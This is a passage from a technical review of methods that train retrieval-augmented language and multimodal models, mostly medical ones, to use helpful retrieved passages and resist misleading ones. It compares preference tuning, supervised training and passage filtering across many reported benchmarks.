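The same result can count as a success or a failure depending on the training target. After Bi and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, the share of its answers to ConFiQA's single-fact questions that matched the false passage rose from 24.0% to 74.3%, while the share that matched the true answer fell from 43.3% to 11.6%. The training succeeded if the target is to follow the passage, but if the target is the true answer, the model lost almost three quarters of its accuracy.

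Bi and colleagues also conclude that more advanced models tend to be less faithful to their context. GPT-4o gave the passage's false answer 12.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the older Llama2-7B. But GPT-4o did better when the target is the true answer, which it gave 56.7% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Llama2-7B.

### KnowPO and the passage target

KnowPO is a text-only method that trains a model to follow passages that answer the question and ignore those that don't. Zhang and colleagues first record the model's answer without any passages. They then choose a conflicting answer, which is either the correct answer or a plausible false one written by GPT-4. The model's answer and the conflicting answer may both be false, because the method requires only that they differ.

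Each prompt contains four passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. In a conflicting context, one passage contains the conflicting answer, one covers the same topic without answering the question, and two cover other topics. An irrelevant context has two passages on related topics and two on unrelated ones, and none of the four answers the question.

Zhang and colleagues train the model to avoid two errors. "Contextual ignorance" means the model ignores a useful passage. "Contextual overinclusion" means it takes its answer from text that doesn't answer the question. The election example produces three preference pairs.

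| Context | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris is the presumed nominee, and Mark Kelly may be her running mate | Harris | Biden | Ignorance |
| The same | Harris | Kelly | Overinclusion |
| Hubert Humphrey became the nominee in 1968 | Biden | Humphrey | Overinclusion |

In the third row, the preferred answer is out of date. Zhang and colleagues prefer it because the model gives that answer without help.

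Two imbalances in the preference pairs affected what the model learned, the first of which was answer length. Answers from the model's own knowledge tended to be longer than answers from the passages, so a model that learned to prefer long answers also learned to prefer its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the answers in standard formats to equalize their average lengths. Without this step, Baichuan2-7B followed conflicting passages 54.45% of the time instead of 80.64%.

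The second imbalance was between pairs that encourage using the context and pairs that encourage disregarding it. Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio of ignorance pairs to overinclusion pairs from irrelevant contexts between 0.2 and 5. More ignorance pairs made the model follow passages more often but also made it easier to distract, so they chose a ratio of about 1:1. This supports the earlier suspicion that MMed-RAG's unequal numbers of rescue and interference pairs could bias its models.

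The next table shows how often each model adopts the answer in a conflicting passage and how often it keeps its own answer when the passages are irrelevant. The medical questions come from CMB, a Chinese dataset that Zhang and colleagues did not train on.

| Model and test | Untuned | Supervised stage only | Supervised stage and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B, SQuAD 2.0 | 43.51% / 9.80% | 71.09% / 36.50% | 80.64% / 38.77% |
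| Llama2-13B, SQuAD 2.0 | 52.71% / 11.95% | 75.96% / 42.87% | 76.11% / 44.64% |
| Baichuan2-7B, medical | 58.69% / 10.66% | 95.66% / 23.70% | 96.23% / 24.12% |
| Llama2-13B, medical | 60.95% / 8.21% | 83.88% / 16.53% | 87.46% / 21.24% |

Most of the improvement came from the supervised stage. DPO then added 9.6 points to Baichuan2's first score on SQuAD 2.0 but only 0.2 to Llama2's. The "over 37%" improvement the paper claims is a relative gain over the best earlier method, from 58.83% to 80.64%.

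The second score remained low. When the passages were irrelevant, the tuned models kept their own answers to the medical questions less than a quarter of the time. Neither score measures whether an answer is correct, so neither can be converted into KUD or KID.

Training on false passages did not seem to teach the models the false facts. When asked questions without passages, the tuned models gave the conflicting answers from training less than 5% of the time.

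### RPO and the probability of the retrieved text

*RPO* uses the truth target and, like MMed-RAG, includes both rescue and interference pairs. The model first receives supervised training on the questions used to build the pairs. It then answers those questions again, and a program collects new pairs for preference tuning.

The method adds a term for the retrieved text, D, to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)] \pm \frac{\beta}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(D\mid q)}{\pi_{ref}(D\mid q)}\right)\right]$$

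Here q is the question and |D| is the length of the text. The sign is positive if the answer based on the text is right and negative if the model's own answer is right. Training therefore makes the model more likely to generate helpful passages and less likely to generate misleading ones. This is meant to teach the model to assess retrieved text as it answers, without a separate evaluator.

Dividing by length keeps a long passage from dominating the loss. If the answers give a margin of 0.5, β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of each token in a helpful passage by 0.2, the new term adds 0.02 to the margin and lowers the loss from 0.474 to 0.467.

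The derivation treats the retrieved text as part of the choice, pairing it with only one of the two answers, but the final loss scores both answers with the text in the prompt. The new term should cancel if both sides include the text, and if only one does, the loss should score the other answer without it. The term is therefore a heuristic, much like the image loss in MMed-RAG, and its usefulness has to be judged from the experiments.

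The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B with retrieval on four sets of factual questions. The last column covers PopQA questions for which all the retrieved information was wrong.

| Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | RGB | PopQA, wrong text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 22.0% | 52.5% | 91.6% | 18.6% |
| Supervised | 51.3% | 36.0% | 54.3% | 94.6% | 19.5% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 53.6% | 43.5% | 51.7% | 96.3% | 19.3% |
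| Supervised, then RPO | 55.8% | 45.3% | 57.6% | 97.3% | 23.5% |

RPO outperformed DPO in every column, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Its largest gain over the untrained model was on Natural Questions, which also supplied the training questions, so some of that gain may come from familiarity with the dataset.

The last column is the most direct test of interference. Ordinary DPO raised accuracy there by only 0.7 points, although its preference pairs covered both failures, while RPO raised it by 4.9 points. The model still answered more than three quarters of these questions incorrectly. Some of those errors would have occurred without retrieval, so not all of them count as interference.

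The choice of training questions also mattered. Supervised training scored 94.6% on RGB when it used only questions where exactly one of the model's two answers was right, and 80.0% when it used all the questions. Using the selected questions also gave better results on PopQA and TriviaQA, but slightly worse results on Natural Questions. HeteroRAG's advantage over its supervised control might likewise come partly from the questions it selected.

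### Several answers to the same question

A model can give many right and wrong answers to one question. RoseRAG, an earlier text-only method, keeps only the hardest pair: the right answer with the lowest probability under the model and the wrong answer with the highest. *RIMS* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses all the sampled answers but gives the hardest ones more weight. For example, if three wrong answers have log-probabilities of −2, −3 and −5, a typical setting would give them about 70%, 26% and 4% of the weight.

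On MultiHopRAG, whose questions require several documents, a model with 1.5 billion parameters exactly matched the reference answer 45.4% of the time with RoseRAG. An unweighted average over four pairs per question raised this to 50.6%, and RIMS weighting raised it to 52.4%, so most of the gain seems to come from using more answers. In seven other comparisons, which add three datasets and a second model, RIMS improved on RoseRAG by 0 to 3.4 points.

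Tian and colleagues show that more answers per question can help even without a new type of pair, which strengthens the earlier doubt about MMed-RAG's ablation.

### Hit-RAG and reinforcement learning

Hit-RAG applies the truth target to multimodal models with long prompts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hit-RAG*, distinguish three failures:

- In "selective information neglect", the model ignores the retrieved evidence and relies on its own knowledge.
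- In "discernment fragility", it accepts irrelevant or false text as true.
- In "reasoning collapse", its reasoning appears sound but its final answer is wrong.

KUD doesn't separate neglect from reasoning collapse, because both can leave an answer wrong despite useful evidence.

The first of Hit-RAG's three training stages is supervised fine-tuning, with prompts that contain as many retrieved documents as the model can handle. The second is DPO, which uses right and wrong answers given with correct evidence and with incorrect evidence. If the model can't produce a right answer, a stronger model supplies one. Hit-RAG can therefore use questions that the model gets wrong both with and without retrieval, which RULE and MMed-RAG discard. But the model may assign the supplied answer a very low probability. RPO points out that DPO can then raise this probability without making the answer the model's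 first choice.

The third stage is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The model writes eight answers, each with a relevance score for every document. An answer earns a reward for being correct and a smaller one if its relevance scores agree with those of a separate ranking model. Each reward $r_i$ then becomes an advantage:

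$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct and earn a correctness reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Ignoring the relevance reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the rest less probable. If all eight are wrong, the correctness reward provides no training signal. Liu and colleagues report that this happened on complex questions and that increasing the group size to 16 or 32 barely helped.

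The Hit-RAG paper reports that its method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 85.12% to 92.97%. But it also gives the tuned model's accuracy as 87.67% in grades 1–6 and 86.82% in grades 7–12. These two groups cover all the questions, so the overall accuracy can't exceed 87.67%. If the grade scores are correct, the gain is at most 2.6 points instead of 7.9. The results for Qwen3-VL-32B have a similar inconsistency: its reported average rose from 93.48% to 94.51%, but both of its grade scores after tuning are above 95%.

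Even if the averages are correct, the ScienceQA comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Hit-RAG adds retrieval and three stages of training, and its training questions and retrieved documents come from the same collections as the tests.

The paper reports the effect of each stage separately only for text models. For Qwen3-8B, retrieval raised the average of the reported scores on seven tasks by 16.7 points, supervised training by a further 5.5, DPO by 2.8 and GRPO by 1.2. Each stage built on the previous one, so the later stages had less room for improvement.

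### Can a model tell a correction from a mistake?

The truth target requires the model to accept retrieved text that corrects it and reject text that misleads it. If nothing in the prompt or the model's weights helps distinguish the two, no training method can teach it to do this. The best it can do is always follow whichever source is usually right. If the text is right in 80% of such cases, always following the text gives the highest possible accuracy, 80%.

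In practice, the model's weights often do contain a clue about which answer is true. Zhang and colleagues found that untuned Baichuan2-7B was generally less likely to adopt a conflicting answer when it had given its own answer a high probability. KnowPO weakened this relationship. That is appropriate when the target is the passage's answer, but it also makes the model less sensitive to a clue it needs when the target is the true answer.

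Confidence isn't enough by itself. Pham and Tran show that the best choice also depends on how often the retrieved text is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{text right})}{P(\text{model right})} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{evidence ratio}$$

Suppose that when the text and the model disagree, the text is right three times as often as the model. The model is very confident in its answer, and such confidence is five times as common when the model is right as when the text is right. The odds that the text is right are then 3/5, so the model's answer is favored. With a better collection, in which the text is right nine times as often as the model, the odds are 9/5, so the text's answer is favored even though the prompt and the model's confidence are the same.

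Preference tuning implicitly teaches the model how much to trust retrieved text. In RULE's preference pairs, whenever the answers conflict, the retrieved text supports the wrong one. A model that learns this pattern will be too skeptical of the text if its collection later improves.

A large disagreement between a model and retrieved text doesn't show which is right. Pham and Tran tested AdaCAD, a decoding method that gives retrieved text more influence the more it changes the model's predictions. With false context, this adjustment was about as strong when the model's own answer was right (0.375 on average) as when it was wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer alone, AdaCAD answered wrongly for 69.7% of the false contexts, compared with 19.9% for ordinary reading.

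Their own text-only system has the model write down its own knowledge of the facts in the context before it answers. On questions the models could answer without any context, this raised accuracy with false contexts from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models therefore had knowledge that they failed to use after reading the false context.

A separate classifier then estimates how likely each candidate answer is to be right, and the user can adjust its prior. The classifier learned from data in which 25% of contexts were right. If it gives an answer from the text a 40% chance of being right, and 75% of the contexts in the user's collection are right, the adjusted chance is 86%. This calculation assumes that only the share of right contexts has changed.

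The system was less useful when the model lacked the knowledge. On a set of questions about housing law, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was wrong 60% of the time on its own. The system scored 2.0 points on these questions, while ordinary reading scored 11.4. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Training can also help a model distinguish true passages from false ones, at least on ConFiQA. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, a reinforcement learning method. The model answers with and without the passage. Training then compares both sets of answers under the prompt that includes the passage and rewards correct answers from either set. TRACE, the method in *Parameters vs. Context*, collects right and wrong answers from debates between models, then combines supervised training with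 a penalty on the wrong answers.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on ConFiQA questions that require several facts, scored by the truth target. Several of those facts are wrong in the false passages.

| Method | True passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 24.66% | 25.82% |
| Plain retrieval | 66.39% | 8.06% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.51% | 37.34% |
| TRACE | 91.05% | 39.04% |

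Accuracy rose in both columns, so neither method just taught the model to always trust or always distrust passages. But ConFiQA's false passages come from replacing names in true ones, which can leave clues that they are false, such as an American president named Željko Komšić. The subjects are also famous, so the model has likely learned some of the facts in training. Plausible errors about obscure subjects would be a harder test.

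For multimodal models, the image is another source of evidence. If a retrieved report describes a mass and the X-ray shows none, a model that reads the image well can reject the report. But the X-ray can't show whether a guideline is out of date or a recommended dose is wrong. For those questions, developers could add publication dates and sources to the prompt to give the model some basis for preferring one passage to another.

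## Supervised training and evidence filtering compared with preference pairs

Preference tuning takes more work than supervised fine-tuning, because each training question needs a wrong answer as well as a right one. The extra work is worthwhile only if the model learns something from the wrong answer that it wouldn't learn from the right one. Developers can also leave the answering model unchanged and filter the retrieved passages, so that fewer misleading ones reach it.

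### Nine versions of DPO

*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised training with nine versions of DPO on two medical models with about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and HuatuoGPT-Vision. None of the prompts included retrieved text, so the results show what a wrong answer adds to medical training in general, but not whether it helps a model use or resist a retrieved report.

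The 10,000 examples for each model came from its original training data. The supervised model learned the correct responses. Most versions of DPO kept those responses as the preferred answers and added a worse answer, a damaged image or both to reject. Some also added a supervised loss term that directly rewards giving the preferred answer a high probability. The table gives average accuracy across the medical question sets VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA.

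| Training | LLaVA-Med-1.5 | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 49.1% |
| Supervised | 41.0% | 51.9% |
| DPO against false details written by GPT-4o | 41.3% | 53.2% |
| The same, with a supervised term | 42.0% | 51.7% |
| DPO against the model's answers to noisy images | 39.0% | 51.1% |
| The same, with a supervised term | 40.6% | 52.4% |
| DPO on the best and worst of 20 sampled answers | 39.0% | 52.7% |
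| Noise over the whole image | 40.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise over the key regions | 41.0% | 52.4% |
| mDPO (worse answer and cropped image) | 41.9% | 50.9% |
| MMedPO (worse answer and noise over the key regions) | 40.1% | 51.8% |

Every version improved on the untrained model, but only 7 of the 18 DPO results beat supervised training. The DPO results ranged from 2.3 points below supervised training to 1.3 points above it. Only DPO against GPT-4o's false details beat supervised training on both models. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of DPO's apparent benefit may come from the additional training itself. The same could be true of the gains from RULE and MMed-RAG.

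Preference tuning was also easier to overdo. The results above come from three passes through the data. After five passes, LLaVA-Med-1.5 scored 42% with supervised training but only 33% to 39% with the nine versions of DPO, no better than the untrained model. HuatuoGPT-Vision showed no such decline.

The results for written reports are more favorable to DPO. Kim and colleagues measured completeness by having GPT-4o check how many statements in a reference report were supported by the model's report. DPO beat supervised training on this measure in 16 of 18 comparisons on MIMIC-CXR. For LLaVA-Med-1.5, supervised training lowered the score from 15.8 to 11.0, while the best version of DPO raised it to 18.3. This fits the earlier point that a wrong answer adds more when answers are long. But seven of the nine DPO versions left LLaVA-Med-1.5 below its untrained score. Supervised training also used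 a learning rate 20 times as high, so it may have done more damage simply because it changed the model more.

Two reviewers with medical backgrounds then looked for misread images in 40 captions and 40 reports from each of four models. They found severe errors in 33 captions from the untrained model, 34 from the supervised model and 20 from the model trained against GPT-4o's false details. For reports, the counts were 33, 31 and 23. Even if DPO mostly turned severe errors into minor ones, as Kim and colleagues object, the benefit is substantial, because they define a severe error as one that could compromise a diagnosis.

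### Pairs that differ in one detail

Kim and colleagues propose to remedy this by choosing the rejected answers more carefully. A program searches each training example for words about the type of scan, the body part, the side of the body or the exact location. GPT-4o then changes only those words, for example from "right" to "left", to create the rejected answer. For image contrasts, a search finds an image that differs in the same detail.

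With 10,000 of these examples, LLaVA-Med-1.5 scored 45.5% using text pairs, 45.6% using image pairs and 45.4% using both, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier version of DPO. It seems to make little difference whether the contrast is in the answer or in the image.

It is less clear that the contrast produced the gain. The program selected examples that mention scan types, body parts and locations, and about three quarters of the test questions match its list of body parts, so the correct answers alone may have prepared the model better for the test. Supervised training on the same 10,000 examples would have settled this, but the only supervised model in the comparison was trained on the original examples.

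### Supervised training on useful and useless references

Supervised training can also include a contrast, by placing good and bad evidence in the same prompt. In 2024, this was the approach of Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SURf*. Their references are images with captions, and they build the training data in five steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers questions from its own earlier training data, and the program keeps 60,000 that it gets wrong.
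2. A search finds images similar to the one in each question, along with their captions.
3. The model answers again with these references. A reference that improves the answer is positive, and one that leaves it unchanged or makes it worse is negative.
4. The program discards questions whose references are all positive or all negative. From the rest, it keeps the positive and the negative reference most similar to the question's image.
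5. After further filtering, 2,000 questions remain. The model trains on the correct answers with both references in the prompt.

SURf trains only on questions that the model missed without retrieval, so its data are one-sided in the opposite way from RULE's. They target failures to use retrieved knowledge and contain no examples of the model keeping an answer it already had right. The negative references do give the model practice at ignoring useless material.

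The table shows accuracy for the version with 7 billion parameters. POPE tests whether the model can tell if an object is present in a photo, and its adversarial questions are about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones shown. VizWiz contains photos taken by blind people. In CIFAR-10, the model sorts small photos into ten classes.

| Test | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | SURf |
|---|---|---|---|
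| POPE, popular objects | 86.1% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| POPE, adversarial | 84.2% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| VizWiz questions | 50.0% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 79.7% | 83.5% |

Plain retrieval lowered accuracy on three of these four tests. On two of those three, the SURf-trained model with references scored higher than the original model without them, but on the adversarial questions it scored slightly lower.

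Sun and colleagues also kept the most similar reference and added one ranked about millionth in the search. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 75.6% for the untrained model and from 83.5% to 80.9% for SURf. However, an obviously unrelated photo is easy to reject, and a report on a similar chest would be harder.

### A harder test of supervised training

Sun, Wang and colleagues, in *VaccineRAG*, repeated this kind of training on newer models. Their 10,000 examples come from WebQA, a dataset that already marks which references help answer each question. GPT-4o added an explanation of why each reference does or doesn't help. They tested the models on 858 questions with helpful references, adding up to five harmful ones. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the arrows show how the score changed from no harmful references to five.

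| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 → 37.3 | 62.4 → 51.8 | 62.3 → 55.0 |
| Supervised, answers only | 49.5 → 42.1 | 61.9 → 54.7 | 49.0 → 44.5 |
| Supervised, with explanations | 50.4 → 45.4 | 60.8 → 58.1 | 57.5 → 54.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 → 52.6 | 59.9 → 58.9 | 63.5 → 59.0 |
| GRPO with separate rewards | 58.9 → 55.6 | 66.3 → 63.7 | 64.2 → 60.4 |

Supervised training on answers alone made all three models lose fewer points to harmful references. But it also lowered InternVL3's score by 13 points without such references, so the trained model did worse than the untrained one throughout. A smaller drop alone therefore does not show that training helped.

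GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in Hit-RAG, here rewards a response for having the right format, judging each reference correctly and citing only the references it judged helpful. In the last row, the rewards for judging and citing references apply only to the relevant part of the response. None of the rewards depends on whether the final answer is correct, so the higher scores suggest that learning to judge evidence also improves answers.

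With five harmful references, ordinary GRPO beat supervised training with explanations by 7.2, 0.8 and 4.7 points. Both methods used the same reference labels. The result supports learning from better and worse responses, but it doesn't show that DPO would do as well.

### Two answers before a decision

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CoRe-MMRAG*, have the model compare its own answer with one from the retrieved text. The prompt contains an image, a question and five Wikipedia articles with pictures, and the model works through four steps:

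1. It answers from its own knowledge.
2. It picks the most relevant article, using both the text and the picture.
3. It answers from that article.
4. If the two answers differ, it decides between them.

In one example, the question asks when an aircraft first flew. On its own, the model gives the correct date, December 20, 1957, but a retrieved article leads it to answer August 29, 1970. Writing down its own answer first lets the model compare that answer with the article. However, the articles are already in the prompt during this first step, so they can influence the answer that is supposed to be independent.

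The training is entirely supervised and uses about 30,000 questions for each benchmark. One part covers questions that the model answers correctly only without retrieval or only with it. MMed-RAG selects its interference and rescue pairs in the same way, but Tian and colleagues train only on the correct answer and discard the wrong one. Running DPO on the same questions and prompts would directly measure what the wrong answer adds.

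The table gives results for Qwen2-VL-7B on InfoSeek and on the single-step questions in Encyclopedic VQA.

| Setting | InfoSeek | Encyclopedic VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no retrieval | 22.1% | 12.7% |
| Untrained, plain retrieval | 40.9% | 17.9% |
| Untrained, four steps | 42.9% | 20.1% |
| Supervised, plain retrieval | 43.0% | 24.3% |
| Supervised, four steps | 46.5% | 27.2% |

The paper's headline gains of 5.6 and 9.3 points are over plain retrieval with no training. The gains over ordinary supervised training are 3.5 and 2.9 points. The four-step prompt adds about two points on each benchmark without any training. Without training on which source to trust, accuracy on InfoSeek fell by 1.0 point.

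Tian and colleagues also report how many of its original correct answers the model keeps when it uses retrieval. Without retrieval, the untrained model answered 23.8% of the questions correctly. The share it still got right with retrieval was 17.6% after ordinary supervised training and 19.3% after their four-step method. If these are shares of the same questions, the model lost about 26% of its original correct answers to interference with ordinary training and 19% with the four-step method. Ordinary training may look especially bad here because that model trained with only the correct article in its prompt, so it had no practice rejecting wrong ones.

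### Filtering the passages

Ling, An and colleagues (2025), in *MMKB-RAG*, also use Qwen2-VL-7B, but they train it to check the evidence before answering. It makes three checks:

- **Need:** The model judges whether the question requires retrieval. It learns this from a record of which questions it can answer alone. The published algorithm prints the two labels the wrong way round, presumably by mistake.
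- **Relevance:** The model scores each passage. In training, a passage counts as relevant if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and as irrelevant if it turned a right answer into a wrong one.
- **Consistency:** The model looks at the remaining passages together and drops, reorders or summarizes them.

The relevance check is trained on the same changes in answer that rescue and interference pairs use, but the label applies to the passage. The table shows what each check adds to a model that has already had supervised training.

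| Checks | Encyclopedic VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 23.6% |
| Need | 30.0% | 24.6% |
| Relevance | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Relevance and consistency | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| All three | 35.9% | 36.4% |

Most of the gain came from the relevance check. Judging whether to retrieve added almost nothing once the other checks were in place, so its main use is probably to save searches.

The relevance check needed little training data. On InfoSeek, accuracy was 35.9% with 2,000 training examples and 33.8% with 100,000. With 2,000 examples labeled by GPT-4o rather than by the answering model, accuracy was 33.1%. Ling and colleagues suggest that the answering model's own labels suit it better, which is plausible because a passage that helps GPT-4o may not help a much smaller model. On Encyclopedic VQA, however, the two sources of labels gave nearly the same result.

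*MMKB-RAG* and *CoRe-MMRAG* use the same backbone and the same two datasets, but they can't be ranked by their scores. On InfoSeek, untrained Qwen2-VL-7B with plain retrieval scored 21.4% in one paper and 40.9% in the other. This gap is larger than the gain from either method, so differences in the passages, prompts or scoring must have affected the scores more than the methods did.

### One set of labels, three losses

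*Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* (Chang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a reranker, a small text model that reorders search results, and leaves the answering model unchanged. The answering model first writes a short passage that might answer the question. The search uses the question and this passage to find 100 candidates, and the reranker chooses one to put in the prompt.

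To label the training data, the answering model answers each question using up to ten of the candidate passages, one at a time. The first passage that leads to a correct answer becomes the positive example, and the first that leads to a wrong answer becomes the negative one. The program skips questions that don't produce both.

Chang and colleagues train the reranker on the same labels with three different losses. Let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be its scores for the positive and negative passages. The contrastive and supervised losses are

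$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = \max(0,\; 0.2 - (s_+ - s_-)) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{sup} = (s_+ - 1)^2 + s_-^2$$

The third is a form of DPO that rewards the reranker for separating the two passages more widely than it did before training.

Suppose the positive passage scores 3 and the negative one scores 2. The order is already right, so the contrastive loss is zero. The supervised loss is 4 + 4 = 8, and it pushes both scores down equally, which doesn't improve the ranking. DPO would still widen the gap if the original reranker gave the same scores.

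The next table shows the answering model's accuracy with the chosen passage. VQA-X contains yes/no questions about photos, and A-OKVQA contains multiple-choice questions that require outside knowledge.

| Reranker training | Qwen3-VL-4B, VQA-X | Qwen3-VL-4B, A-OKVQA | Qwen3.5-2B, VQA-X | Qwen3.5-2B, A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.0% | 90.3% | 79.8% |
| Supervised | 95.7% | 85.8% | 92.5% | 80.8% |
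| DPO | 96.1% | 87.2% | 93.3% | 82.5% |
| Contrastive | 96.3% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 84.7% |

The supervised loss performed worst of the three in every column. But unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, it also uses the negative passages. The results therefore support comparing passages over giving each one a fixed target score, but the experiment doesn't test whether negative examples are necessary.

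The labels mattered more than the loss on A-OKVQA. Chang and colleagues also tried labeling passages by how probable they made the correct answer, without checking the model's answer. Training on these labels with the contrastive loss gave 82.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 77.0% for Qwen3.5-2B, both worse than the untrained reranker.

A passage can be labeled positive even if it didn't help the model. If the model can already answer correctly on its own, any harmless passage counts as positive. *MMKB-RAG* avoids this problem by also checking the model's answer without retrieval.

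### Data, cost and the two failures

The methods need different amounts of data and add different amounts of work to each answer.

| Method | Training data | Work added after the search | Usage failures | Interference failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs (MMed-RAG) | About 10,000 pairs for question answering | None | Rescue pairs | Interference pairs |
| SURf | 2,000 questions, from 60,000 errors | None | Trains on missed questions | Only indirectly, through useless references |
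| CoRe-MMRAG | About 30,000 questions per benchmark | Two draft answers and a choice of article | Trains on questions that retrieval repaired | Trains on questions that retrieval spoiled |
| MMKB-RAG | As few as 2,000 examples for the relevance check | A judgment on each passage and a consistency check | Keeps helpful passages | Removes misleading passages |
| Chang and colleagues' reranker | Up to ten trial answers per question | Scores for 100 candidates | Selects a helpful passage | Avoids a misleading passage |

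Every method except ordinary supervised training takes more work than its number of training examples suggests, because the model has to be run many times to find useful cases. Preference tuning and SURf do this once, before anyone uses the system. SURf took about 1.3 seconds longer per caption than the model did without retrieval, mostly because of the search and the longer prompt. MMKB-RAG runs its checks for every answer. With five passages, it makes one judgment about retrieval, five about relevance and one about consistency, then answers, so it uses a large model eight times where plain retrieval uses it once. Training-free corrections such as BAIR need no examples, but they also add computation to each answer.

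A filter can prevent a usage failure when the useful passage is buried among irrelevant ones, but not when the model has the right passage and fails to apply it to the image, which may be the case for many of HeteroRAG's remaining errors. Changing how the model uses evidence requires a different prompt, a correction to its processing or further training. HeteroRAG's comparison with a supervised control is still the best direct evidence for training on preference pairs.

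Filters are easier to replace. When a hospital changes its document collection, it can retrain a small reranker and keep the answering model. But the reranker's training labels depend on what the current answering model can answer, so a new answering model may need a new reranker.

Developers can also combine a filter with preference tuning. But if the filter removes most misleading reports before the program looks for mistakes, few interference pairs will remain, and the model will get little training in resisting the reports that get through. Training on both filtered and unfiltered prompts would probably avoid this.

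## Whether the gains carry over to other models and data

Most of the results for RULE and MMed-RAG come from one model, LLaVA-Med-1.5, and most of those for HeteroRAG come from Lingshu-7B. Whether a hospital with a different model, patients and archive should expect similar gains depends on four separate claims, and researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

| Claim | Tests so far |
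|---|---|
| The recipe works when someone repeats it on another model | Several medical models |
| Pairs built from one model's mistakes help another model | No clear test |
| A tuned model keeps its gains on new datasets | A few tests of MMed-RAG and HeteroRAG |
| A tuned model keeps its gains with another retriever or with deliberately misleading text | Indirect tests of other retrievers and one small test with misleading passages |

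One of these claims can be true without the other. For instance, the recipe could work on every model developers try and still produce models that fail when the archive changes.

### The recipe on other backbones

Xia and colleagues repeated RULE's tuning on LLaVA-Med-1.0, the predecessor of LLaVA-Med-1.5, and report that accuracy rose by an average of 16.7%. When they applied MMed-RAG to the same model, its score rose from 61.73 to 80.32 on the IU-Xray questions and from 59.54 to 78.49 on the Harvard-FairVLMed questions. These scores are presumably averages of accuracy, F1 and AUROC, as in MMed-RAG's ablations.

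The gains of 18.6 and 19.0 points on LLaVA-Med-1.0 are close to the 16.8 and 20.6 points on LLaVA-Med-1.5, but both sets of gains combine the effects of retrieval and tuning. On LLaVA-Med-1.5, tuning accounted for only 6.2 and 11.4 points, and there is no such breakdown for LLaVA-Med-1.0.

Xia and colleagues then applied MMed-RAG's tuning to three models that each specialize in one field.

| Model and test | Measure | Original model | With MMed-RAG's tuning |
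|---|---|---|---|
| RadFM, IU-Xray questions | Accuracy | 26.67% | 48.39% |
| | AUROC | 55.31 | 59.70 |
| Quilt-LLaVA, PMC-OA pathology questions | Accuracy | 62.59% | 64.72% |
| | AUROC | 56.96 | 61.39 |
| RetinaVLM, Harvard-FairVLMed reports | BLEU | 19.96 | 22.26 |
| | METEOR | 13.52 | 16.87 |

Tuning raised RadFM's score by almost 22 points, but the tuned model still scored about 25 points lower than a program that always answered "no" would.

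RadFM's accuracy and F1 also let us estimate how its answers changed. It answered "yes" to about 79% of the questions before tuning and about 58% afterwards. It found roughly the same share of the true "yes" cases (60% before and 63% after), but its accuracy on the "no" cases rose from 15% to 43%. Most of the overall accuracy gain therefore came from answering "no" more often. The smaller rise in AUROC, where 50 is chance, is a better guide to how much the model improved at using the image and the reports to distinguish "yes" cases from "no" cases.

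Quilt-LLaVA gained 2.1 points, and LLaVA-Med-1.5 gained 5.3 on the same questions. Quilt-LLaVA started higher, and the two models finished within 0.2 points of each other. As with LLaVA-Med-1.0, the table has no row for Quilt-LLaVA with retrieval but without tuning.

Chen and colleagues tested HeteroRAG on three backbones. They reused the same retriever and query writer but repeated the preference tuning for each backbone.

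| Model | OMVQA-Rad | OMVQA-Oph | Quilt-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 53.67% → 59.67% | 56.83% → 68.42% | 66.18% → 69.10% |
| HuatuoGPT-V-7B | 72.08% → 76.92% | 81.83% → 84.33% | 66.18% → 70.55% |
| Lingshu-7B | 74.92% → 80.42% | 80.83% → 86.00% | 49.27% → 72.89% |

All nine results improved, which is the best evidence that the recipe isn't tied to one model. The gains also don't shrink steadily as the models get stronger. On OMVQA-Rad, HeteroRAG removed 13% of LLaVA-Med's errors, 17% of HuatuoGPT-V's and 22% of Lingshu's. On OMVQA-Oph, it removed 27%, 14% and 27%, in the same order.

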